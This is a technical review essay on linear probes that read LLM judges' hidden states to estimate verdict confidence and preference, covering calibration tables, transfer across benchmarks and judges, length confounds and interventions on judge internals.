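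Radharapu and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, which avoids this problem. But they compared loss functions on PPE, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and report no separate validation scores for that choice. This probably made little difference. For two of the three judges in the comparison, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, squared error was also the best loss on both parts of PPE, so they would have chosen it from PPE alone. For GPT-OSS-20B, one version of focal loss did better on PPE.

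### Whether JudgeBench is really new

JudgeBench and PPE Correctness both take questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 college-level exam questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 620 pairs, 350 with answers written by GPT-4o and 270 with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group includes 154 pairs from MMLU-Pro, for a total of 308. The rest come from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which PPE doesn't use.

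The two benchmarks probably share few questions. PPE contains at most 512 of MMLU-Pro's questions, or 4.3%. If the MMLU-Pro questions in both benchmarks were chosen at random, about 13 of the 308 pairs would use a question that is also in PPE, and the probe's training sample would include only about 8 of those questions. The overlap could be a few times higher, because both benchmarks favour questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Radharapu and colleagues don't mention comparing the two lists of questions, which would show the exact overlap.

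Shared questions are therefore unlikely to explain the results on JudgeBench. But half of its questions are of the same kind as some in the training data, so it tests a smaller change than "out-of-distribution" suggests. RewardBench differs more from the training data because it consists largely of chat and safety comparisons, although its mathematics problems come from a collection built on MATH, another of PPE's sources.

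### Calibration on JudgeBench and RewardBench

The probes were better calibrated than the output-based methods on JudgeBench and worse on RewardBench. The tables show the ECE for each method (lower is better). The "constant" column shows the estimated ECE when the confidence for every verdict is set to the judge's average accuracy on the training data.

JudgeBench:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Constant | Verbalized | Majority | Probe |
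|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.9% | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| J1-Llama 8B | 54.9% | 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Llama 70B | 64.4% | 0.01 | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| J1-Llama 70B | 66.9% | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.7% | 0.07 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| J1-Qwen 32B | 77.6% | 0.06 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
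| Llama 4 Scout | 57.8% | 0.04 | 0.131 | 0.284 | 0.077 |

RewardBench:

| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Constant | Verbalized | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 74.3% | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| J1-Llama 8B | 84.4% | 0.24 | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |
| Llama 70B | 89.0% | 0.23 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| J1-Llama 70B | 94.4% | 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 32B | 93.8% | 0.21 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
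| J1-Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.22 | 0.043 | 0.249 | 0.128 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.192 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.1% | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.088 |

On JudgeBench, the probe has the lowest ECE of the three real methods for seven of the eight judges, and the lowest weighted Kuiper statistic for all eight. On RewardBench, verbalized confidence has a lower ECE than the probe for every judge, and the probe has a lower weighted Kuiper statistic only for Llama 4 Scout.

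Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the judges' high accuracy on RewardBench. They argue that verbalized confidence is usually too high, so it looks well calibrated when the judge is nearly always right. Their figures for the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge support this. If that judge was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its average verbalized confidence there was about 0.81, the sum of its accuracy (0.549) and its ECE (0.263). On RewardBench the average was between 0.84 and 0.85. The excellent ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench is therefore mostly a coincidence, because the judge's confidence hardly changed while its accuracy happened to rise from 55% to 84%, close to that confidence.

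They also say that probes are designed to temper overconfidence, but squared error penalizes underconfidence just as much. A simpler explanation is that the probes learned from verdicts that were right only 54% to 72% of the time, and their confidence didn't rise enough when the comparisons became easier. A probe trained on easy comparisons could just as well be overconfident on hard ones, so a developer shouldn't count on a probe to err toward underconfidence.

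### How far the probes track difficulty

Comparing the probes with a constant confidence gives an estimate of how much they adjust. Llama 70B was right on about 66% of the training data, so a constant confidence of 0.66 would have an ECE of about 0.01 on JudgeBench, where the judge was right on 64% of pairs, and 0.23 on RewardBench, where it was right on 89%. The probe's ECE was 0.077 on JudgeBench and 0.067 on RewardBench. The constant is much worse on RewardBench but better on JudgeBench, because the judge happened to be about as accurate there as in training.

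For Qwen 32B, the constant is 0.72. It would have an ECE of 0.07 on JudgeBench and 0.21 on RewardBench, against 0.059 and 0.106 for the probe. Over all eight judges, the constant beats the probe for six on JudgeBench, while the probe beats the constant for seven on RewardBench. (Some of the probes' error on JudgeBench is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated estimator could have an ECE of about 0.04 with so few pairs.)

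These estimates weight the five subjects in PPE Correctness equally and use accuracies from runs in which the judge also stated its confidence. Those runs may differ slightly from the ones used for the probes.

The ECE also limits how far a probe's average confidence can be from the judge's accuracy, because it can never be smaller than the gap between the two. Llama 70B's probe must therefore have had an average confidence of at least 0.890 − 0.067 = 0.823 on RewardBench. That is at least 0.17 above its training average, when the judge's accuracy had risen by 0.23. The probe made at least 71% of the adjustment it needed. In general, the minimum share is

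1 − (probe's ECE)/(constant's ECE).

The minimum is 50% for Qwen 32B, 43% for both J1-Llama 70B and J1-Qwen 32B, 21% for J1-Llama 8B, and 17% for both Llama 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For Llama 4 Scout, the calculation doesn't guarantee any adjustment. If a probe was underconfident in every bin, as the explanation by Radharapu and colleagues suggests, its minimum is also the exact value.

So most of the probes respond to easier comparisons, which a constant confidence estimate can't do, and the probe for Llama 70B responds strongly. However, as with the subjects in PPE, a probe could do this just by detecting an easier kind of comparison. Radharapu and colleagues don't report an AUROC for RewardBench, and on JudgeBench the AUROC for Llama 70B's probe was only 0.58.

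### Preference probes on a new benchmark

Mukherjee and Sitaram found much worse transfer between benchmarks. A preference probe trained on the adversarial part of LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lost 0.29 in accuracy against a baseline they don't state. If the baseline is the judges' raw verdict, which was right on 62% of RewardBench 2, the transferred probe was right on only about a third of the pairs, far below chance. In that case, the probe must have learned something that points to the wrong answer on the new benchmark, and reversing its choices would give about 67% accuracy, roughly what order averaging achieves without labels.

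Training on several benchmarks at once helped a little, with a gain of 0.03 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.076) on a dataset left out of the training pool. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram left out one benchmark at a time, the probe beat the verdict on only one of eight. They don't explain how the two tests differ, so the gain of 0.03 is weak evidence. They conclude that a probe needs a small set of labels from the data the developer will use it on.

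The two papers measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim by Radharapu and colleagues that their probes generalize robustly. A correctness probe that falls back on predicting the judge's usual accuracy can be well calibrated on a new benchmark of similar difficulty, as the constant shows. A preference probe has no such fallback. Its accuracy drops to 50% if nothing it learned carries over, and below 50% if what it learned is misleading.

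The training data were also very different. PPE covers five subjects and open-ended chat, while the pairs in LLMBar all contain a deliberate trap. A correctness probe trained on LLMBar alone might transfer just as badly, and a preference probe trained on PPE might do better. Neither paper tested this. It is also unknown how much worse a correctness probe becomes at ranking verdicts on a new benchmark.

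The most encouraging transfer result involves another target. Shaik and colleagues took the probes they had trained on JudgeBench to predict flipped verdicts and applied them unchanged to MT-Bench. Flips were much rarer there:

| Judge | Flips, JudgeBench | Flips, MT-Bench | AUROC, MT-Bench | Brier, probe | Brier, constant at MT-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 38% | 0.69 | 0.234 | 0.235 |
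| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 17% | 0.74 | 0.135 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 17% | 0.85 | 0.110 | 0.143 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.150 | 0.155 |

The last column is calculated from the flip rates. It is a demanding baseline because a developer would need MT-Bench labels to know the right constant. The probes still beat it, slightly for three judges and clearly for Qwen3 8B. This may be partly because a flip depends only on the judge's behaviour, while a quality label can mean "correct" on one benchmark and "preferred" on another.

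Higher-capacity probes probably won't fix poor transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), which studied confidence in question answering, found that they sometimes made better use of weak features but didn't consistently transfer better than linear probes. Yang and colleagues replaced linear probes with small neural networks on the same data and saw no difference in performance.

### Moving a probe to another judge

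An ordinary linear probe is specific to one judge, because the same entry of the hidden state can represent different things in different judges. The lens probe avoids this problem because it uses how strongly each layer favours one verdict over the other, which has the same meaning in every judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a lens probe on 49 judges and applied it to the fiftieth. On LLMBar, the probe was on average 8 percentage points more accurate than the new judge's own verdicts, and it beat those verdicts for 78% of judges. It was 1 point less accurate than the verdicts on JudgeBench and 3 points less accurate on RewardBench 2. The judges' own verdicts are right on only 46% to 48% of LLMBar pairs, so the transferred probe still reached only about 53% to 56% there, compared with 76% for a lens probe trained on the judge itself.

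Adding answer length raised the gain to 0.32 on LLMBar and 0.27 on RewardBench 2. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't count this as transfer between judges, because length alone predicts most of the labels on both benchmarks.

They say the method uses none of the new judge's labels, but a preference label belongs to the comparison, not the judge. A developer who has labelled pairs for one judge can run a new judge on the same pairs, save its hidden states and train a new probe with the old labels. For a correctness probe, the developer only needs to check the new verdicts against the existing answer key or human choices. Retraining the probes of Radharapu and colleagues this way would take 4,000 runs of the new judge and no new annotation. Transfer between judges would save those runs, while transfer to a new benchmark would save labels, which usually cost more.

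### Recalibrating with a few new labels

When a probe still ranks verdicts well on new data but its confidences are too high or too low, a small number of labels can be enough to correct the confidences. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports this problem in question answering, where the ranking of probes trained for factual questions carried over to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but their probability scale did not.

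The simplest repair is Platt scaling with α fixed at 1. Only β then has to be fitted, and it is a constant added to the log-odds log(c/(1 − c)) of every confidence c. Suppose a developer labels 50 verdicts from a new benchmark. The probe gives 20 of them a confidence of 0.6 and the other 30 a confidence of 0.8, for an average of 0.72, but 45 of the 50 (90%) are correct. Setting β = 1.3 raises the two confidences to 0.85 and 0.94, and the average over the 50 verdicts to 0.90, which matches the accuracy. The developer then applies the same β to all the unlabelled verdicts.

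About 100 labels can be enough for the correction. For a judge that is right 89% of the time, the accuracy measured on 100 verdicts has a standard error of about 0.03. That is less than half of the probe's ECE for Llama 70B on RewardBench and about a sixth of its ECE for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the correction is only right on average. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning, and a judge that is much better at one than another would need a separate β and separate labels for each.

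The developer could also use the same labels to set a new constant confidence estimate, which would be about as well calibrated as the recalibrated probe. Adding β doesn't change how the probe ranks verdicts, so the recalibrated probe is worth using only if the original probe ranked them better than chance.

With a few hundred labels, the developer can fit α as well. An α close to 0 means the probe's confidences carry almost no information about the new data, and the rescaling gives every verdict nearly the same confidence. A negative α means verdicts with higher confidence are more often wrong. The developer can't test the result on the labels used for fitting, so some labels have to be set aside for testing, with all comparisons for the same question kept on the same side of the split.

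## What the probe may be reading

A probe that predicts which verdicts are right relies on something in the hidden state that correlates with correctness, but its score doesn't show what that is. Low confidence could come from at least five sources, each of which needs a different test.

| What the probe may read | Example | Test that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own doubt | This judge came close to choosing A for the coat | Check whether another judge's hidden states predict this judge's errors equally well |
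| Difficulty of the item | Successive percentages trip up most models | Rank right and wrong verdicts on the same question |
| Hedging in the reasoning | The judge wrote "I may be missing something" | Train a classifier on the written reasoning with the same labels |
| Surface features | Answer B is much longer than answer A | Remove length and formatting from the hidden states, or balance the pairs |
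| Annotators' habits | The people who compared the toasts like short ones | Score the probe against other people's labels for the same pairs |

What the probe detects affects how useful it is. If it detects only hedging, a text classifier could do the same job without access to the model, and if it detects length, it will fail wherever length stops predicting the label.

### Doubt or difficulty

Difficulty is a property of the comparison, so it affects many judges, while doubt, as used here, is specific to one judge on one run. Both are correlated with errors, so a test that pools many questions can't distinguish between them.

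Campos and colleagues found that their predictors of whether a program is correct carried over between benchmarks largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. The same predictors had limited success ranking programs written for the same problem. But difficulty doesn't always explain all of the signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, reports that some signal remains when comparing two answers to the same question.

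PPE Correctness contains up to five pairs for each question, so the data already exist to check whether a judge's probe only recognizes hard questions. Such a probe would have an AUROC of about 0.5 among pairs from the same question. Radharapu and colleagues don't report this within-question AUROC.

Swapping the answers gives a stricter test. If the judge then prefers the other answer, one of its two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, even though the question and answers are the same. Both verdicts also have the same letter, so a probe can't use the letter to tell them apart. Shaik and colleagues found that judges flipped in this way on 32% to 50% of 534 JudgeBench pairs, which would give at least 170 matched cases per judge. A probe that ranks the right verdict above the wrong one must be using more than difficulty, but it could still be using the length of the chosen answer.

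To check whether a probe reads a judge's own doubt, a developer could train a second probe on a different judge's hidden states to predict the first judge's errors. If the second probe does as well as the first, the information concerns the comparison rather than the first judge's doubt. The two judges should be about equally accurate, since a much stronger judge's states may predict the other's errors because they encode the right answer.

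### Hedging words

Radharapu and colleagues ask the judge to express doubt partly so that the probe can use "linguistic hedging signals". This may well improve the probe, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the judge writes "I'm not certain that the two changes cancel" and then picks B, a low confidence estimate from the probe might reflect only that sentence, which any reader of the text could notice.

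A classifier trained on the written reasoning is therefore a necessary control. It should use the same 4,000 labels and data split as the probe, and a third classifier should get both the text and the hidden state. If the text alone does as well as the hidden state, the developer doesn't need the model's internals and can use the method with commercial judges too. If the combination clearly beats the text, the hidden state contains information the classifier couldn't get from the text.

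Radharapu and colleagues report no such classifier. The judge's stated confidence is a weaker control because it squeezes all the reasoning into one number.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes such a control, though not for judges. The task was to predict whether an answer would be correct, using only answers that had not yet named a result after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens, ignoring their order. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.032 to 0.206, so the probe was better, but with only 45 wrong answers out of 412, the size of its lead is uncertain. The paper also reports that, across questions, some methods that use the visible text do at least as well as the hidden states.

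A developer could also delete the hedging sentence from the reasoning, run the edited text through the judge with the verdict unchanged, and recompute the probe's score. A large jump in confidence would mean the probe had relied on the wording, since the argument is the same.

Reward models offer direct evidence that hidden states represent hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built an "uncertainty" probe from pairs of texts with the same question and the same answer. One text began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and the other stated the answer directly. The probe direction p is the average hidden state for the hedged texts minus the average for the direct ones, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the reward model's hidden states:

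h_new = h − (p·h)p.

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, −1, 0.5), then p·h is 0.4 and the new state is (1.76, −1.32, 0.5). The dot product of the new state with p is zero, so no information can be read from it along that direction.

All five reward models originally preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Removing the direction shifted their choices towards hedged answers. Where the original and edited models disagreed on RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The answers the edited models chose expressed significantly more uncertainty (p < 0.001), while average accuracy stayed at 70.1%.

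The name "uncertainty probe" is misleading here, because the texts used to build the probe differed only in wording. Its direction represents hedging in the answer, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong. Information about reliability seems to lie partly outside this direction. After the direction was removed, the reward models still tended to prefer direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly when the answers contained no hedging, and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly.

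The same operation would work on a judge. One could remove the hedging direction, retrain the correctness probe and measure how much its performance drops. A drop wouldn't prove that the probe had relied only on wording. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence ratings to correct answers and measured how well each reward model's preferred rating tracked its accuracy. Removing the directions for those ratings raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the wording of confidence and actual reliability were apparently entangled.

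### Length and formatting

Length can predict correctness even when no answers are being compared. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict, before the model writes a program, whether it will pass its tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone had 0.657. Comparing the probe only with chance (0.5) would therefore overstate what the hidden states contribute. The correctness probes for judges have no published length baseline.

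For preference probes, Mukherjee and Sitaram checked surface features in some detail. They measured nine features of each pair, including length, position, and formatting such as lists, headers and bold type. For every number in the hidden state, they fitted a linear formula that predicts it from those features, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. As a further control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, which should bring accuracy down to chance. The results on the adversarial part of LLMBar were:

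| Probe | Full hidden state | Nine features removed | Removed, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 75.8% | 61.0% | 50.0% |
| Residual stream | 84.6% | 68.6% | 50.7% |

The residual-stream probe loses 16 points but stays well above chance. Length accounts for most of the loss. On the four benchmarks where both corrections were tested, removing length alone gave nearly the same accuracy as removing all nine features.

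The 16 points don't measure how much of the probe's success came from length. Better answers on LLMBar tend to be shorter by design, so subtracting everything correlated with length probably removes some information about quality too.

The correction can also remove too little, because it subtracts only the linear effect of length. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 when answer A is longer and −1 when B is, and four pairs have length differences of −300, −10, 10 and 300 words. The best-fitting line predicts 0.03 for the difference of 10 words and 1.03 for the difference of 300. Subtracting these predictions leaves 0.97 and −0.03, so the entry still shows which answer is longer when the lengths are close. Mukherjee and Sitaram's second control, a subset of LLMBar balanced for length, therefore provides better evidence. The probe was right on 68.4% of those pairs, and the order-averaged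 verdict was right on 48.2%.

On RewardBench 2, much less of the probe's accuracy remains after the controls. The nine surface features alone predict 98.0% of the labels. With those features removed, the probe beat its shuffled control by 8.6 points, which means it was about 59% accurate if the control was near 50%. The judges' order-averaged verdicts were 68.4% accurate, but the judges could still use length, so the comparison is unfair to the probe. Even so, most of the probe's large advantage on this benchmark could come from surface features.

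### The surface-confound score

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a diagnostic for this problem, the surface-confound score. It is the accuracy, on held-out pairs, of a classifier whose only inputs are the lengths of the two answers. Computing it requires some labels but no hidden states. The last two columns show how many percentage points the lens probe gains over the judges' verdicts.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Gain over raw verdict | Gain over order-averaged verdict |
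|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | +22.0 | +15.6 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | +27.5 | +30.2 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | +17.8 | +5.3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | +11.3 | +4.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | +5.7 | +0.7 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | +5.8 | +1.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | +1.2 | −1.9 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between the score and the gain over the raw verdict is 0.90. The correlation with the gain over the order-averaged verdict is the same, because the benchmarks rank in the same order on both gains. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one of them is dropped.

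Mukherjee and Sitaram's explanation is that length biases the judge's output, while its hidden states still contain information about which answer is better. But the probe may have learned only which length to prefer, because it is trained on the benchmark's own labels and hidden states represent length. The gain would then also rise with the score, so the correlation fits both explanations equally well. The length-controlled result on LLMBar favours the first, and RewardBench 2 adds little to that evidence.

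On LLMBar, a classifier that uses only length beats the lens probe but not the residual-stream probe. On RewardBench 2, it beats the lens probe by about 12 points and the residual-stream probe by about 5. It would be a poor judge elsewhere, since it is barely better than chance on JudgeBench.

### Decoding, influence and use

Even a probe that passes every surface control supports only a modest claim. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three:

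- **Decoding:** a probe can predict the better answer from the hidden state.
- **Influence:** changing the hidden state changes the verdict.
- **Use:** the judge relied on the information the probe found when it reached its verdict.

They present evidence for decoding and influence but say they haven't shown use. Evidence of use would be needed to say that a judge "knew" the coat costs €75 and chose €80 anyway.

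Their evidence for influence comes from interventions on 41 judges. In one experiment, they ran a comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and copied the hidden state at the verdict position from one run into the other. They did this at ten depths and recorded the earliest at which the copy usually changed the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the model. The logit lens could not read the final verdict until 91%, and the copy took effect before the lens could read the verdict in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. By the middle layers, the hidden state already largely determines which letter the judge will give. But copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, so the experiment doesn't show which part mattered.

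Other edits were more selective. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing a length direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with the human labels didn't improve. It should have improved if the judge had already formed a correct preference and length bias was overriding it. The result is evidence against that simple explanation, but the judge may still use the information the probe finds.

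In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced which connections inside five open models affect a judgment. They asked the models for the same judgment in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a category such as "Yes" or "No". The connections common to both formats, which they call the Latent Evaluator, lie in the middle and late layers. Separate branches near the output turn its result into a number or a word. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the judgment signal.

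Disabling the Latent Evaluator made the models' judgments collapse. It also damaged their factual knowledge, though in four of the five models it generally did no more damage than disabling the same number of random parts. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% with the Latent Evaluator disabled, and to 20% with random parts disabled. In Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 79% to 18% with the Latent Evaluator disabled, but only to 56% with random parts disabled, so in that model judging isn't cleanly separate from its other abilities.

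These results make it plausible that a probe on a middle layer can read the judge's own assessment before the output stage distorts it, though that assessment may be wrong.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) manipulated bias in judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative notes like this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. The cue also shifted the hidden state in a consistent direction. Adding that direction to the hidden state for an answer without the cue lowered its score, and subtracting it for an answer with the cue brought the score back up. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

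A predictor based on these directions also predicted whether a negative cue would lower the judge's score, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks. A language model given only the text scored 0.63, but it was not trained on the outcomes, so part of the gap comes from the predictor's training on those labels. Xu and colleagues claim that changing the direction is sufficient to change the score, but not that the judge normally uses that direction to reach a score.

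Interventions can also have side effects. *Breaking the Mirror* added directions to evaluators' activations to stop the evaluators from favouring their own writing. The directions worked in up to 97% of cases, but they also made legitimate evaluations unstable.

### Why influence doesn't establish use

Campos and colleagues warn that an edit can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. A small invented judge shows how decoding and influence can both hold for the same direction without any use. Its hidden state has three entries:

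- h₁ is 1 when A is the better answer and −1 when B is. No later layer reads it.
- h₂ is 0 in every normal run, but later layers would respond to it if it changed.
- h₃ is 0.5 when A is longer and −0.5 when B is.

The judge chooses A if 2h₂ + h₃ is above zero. Since h₂ is always 0, it decides on length alone.

A probe along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) outputs 0.71 when A is better and −0.71 when B is, so it always identifies the better answer. In one run, B is both better and longer, and the state is (−1, 0, −0.5). Replacing the state's component along v with the one from a run in which A is better changes the state to (0, 1, −0.5). The sum is now 1.5, so the judge switches to A. The direction therefore predicts the better answer perfectly and controls the verdict, even though the judge never uses quality to decide.

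To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to trace it through unedited runs and see which later parts of the model use it and how much the verdict depends on those parts. Xu and colleagues name two methods that could do this, path patching and causal tracing, but leave that test for separate work. A developer who only wants a confidence estimate doesn't need the answer, because a probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. Mukherjee and Sitaram make much the same point about their probes. However, the correlation a probe depends on may not hold on other data, as the failure of their probes to transfer between benchmarks shows.

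### When the label is one person's taste

A probe trained on human labels partly learns what those particular annotators liked, and annotators disagree. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on HH-RLHF, where annotators agree about 63% of the time. They describe the probes' accuracy as roughly 60% to 62%, although their detailed results range from 57.7% to 61.5%. They conclude that the probes are close to the limit set by human consistency.

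Agreement between annotators isn't the limit on accuracy, however. Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²,

while a predictor that always picks the popular answer matches a random person with probability m. If m is 0.755 for every pair, people agree 63% of the time and the best predictor is right 75.5% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, both figures are 63%. An agreement rate of 63% is therefore compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 63% to 75.5%, and the HH-RLHF probes could be far below it.

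A probe can be right more often than people agree with one another. On MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's residual-stream probe was right on 75.6% of its pairs, while people agreed on only 64.6%. By the same calculation, the ceiling for predicting one person's choice on MT-Bench is between 64.6% and 77.0%.

Disagreement among annotators can also be hard to distinguish from a probe's reliance on response length. On HH-RLHF and another preference dataset, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the probes' errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length, which they regard as the most subjective cases. But a probe that relied on length would also fail on these pairs, because length would not help it choose between the responses. Having several people label the pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they mostly agreed, subjectivity would not explain the errors.

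Confidence also means something different when the label is a matter of taste. For a mathematics problem, a confidence of 0.7 means that about 30% of such verdicts are mistakes, which a better judge or a careful person could find. If 70% of people prefer one retirement toast and the judge picks it, 0.7 is the correct confidence and there is no mistake to find. Sending the comparison to one reviewer could reduce agreement with the annotators, because a random reviewer would match a random annotator's choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% for the judge. Asking several people, or keeping the 70–30 split as the label, would be more useful.

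The probe's confidence estimate also depends on whose preferences the labels record. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a preference dataset that records where its annotators live and how old they are. In models with no preference training, the average hidden states for preferred and rejected answers were clearly separated. Standard preference training greatly reduced or eliminated this gap, though it tended to widen the gap on mainstream datasets. They infer that models trained towards mainstream preferences make poor judges for other groups. Distances between averages are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but a developer can test it for a particular group by collecting a few hundred labels from that group and checking how often verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 match them.
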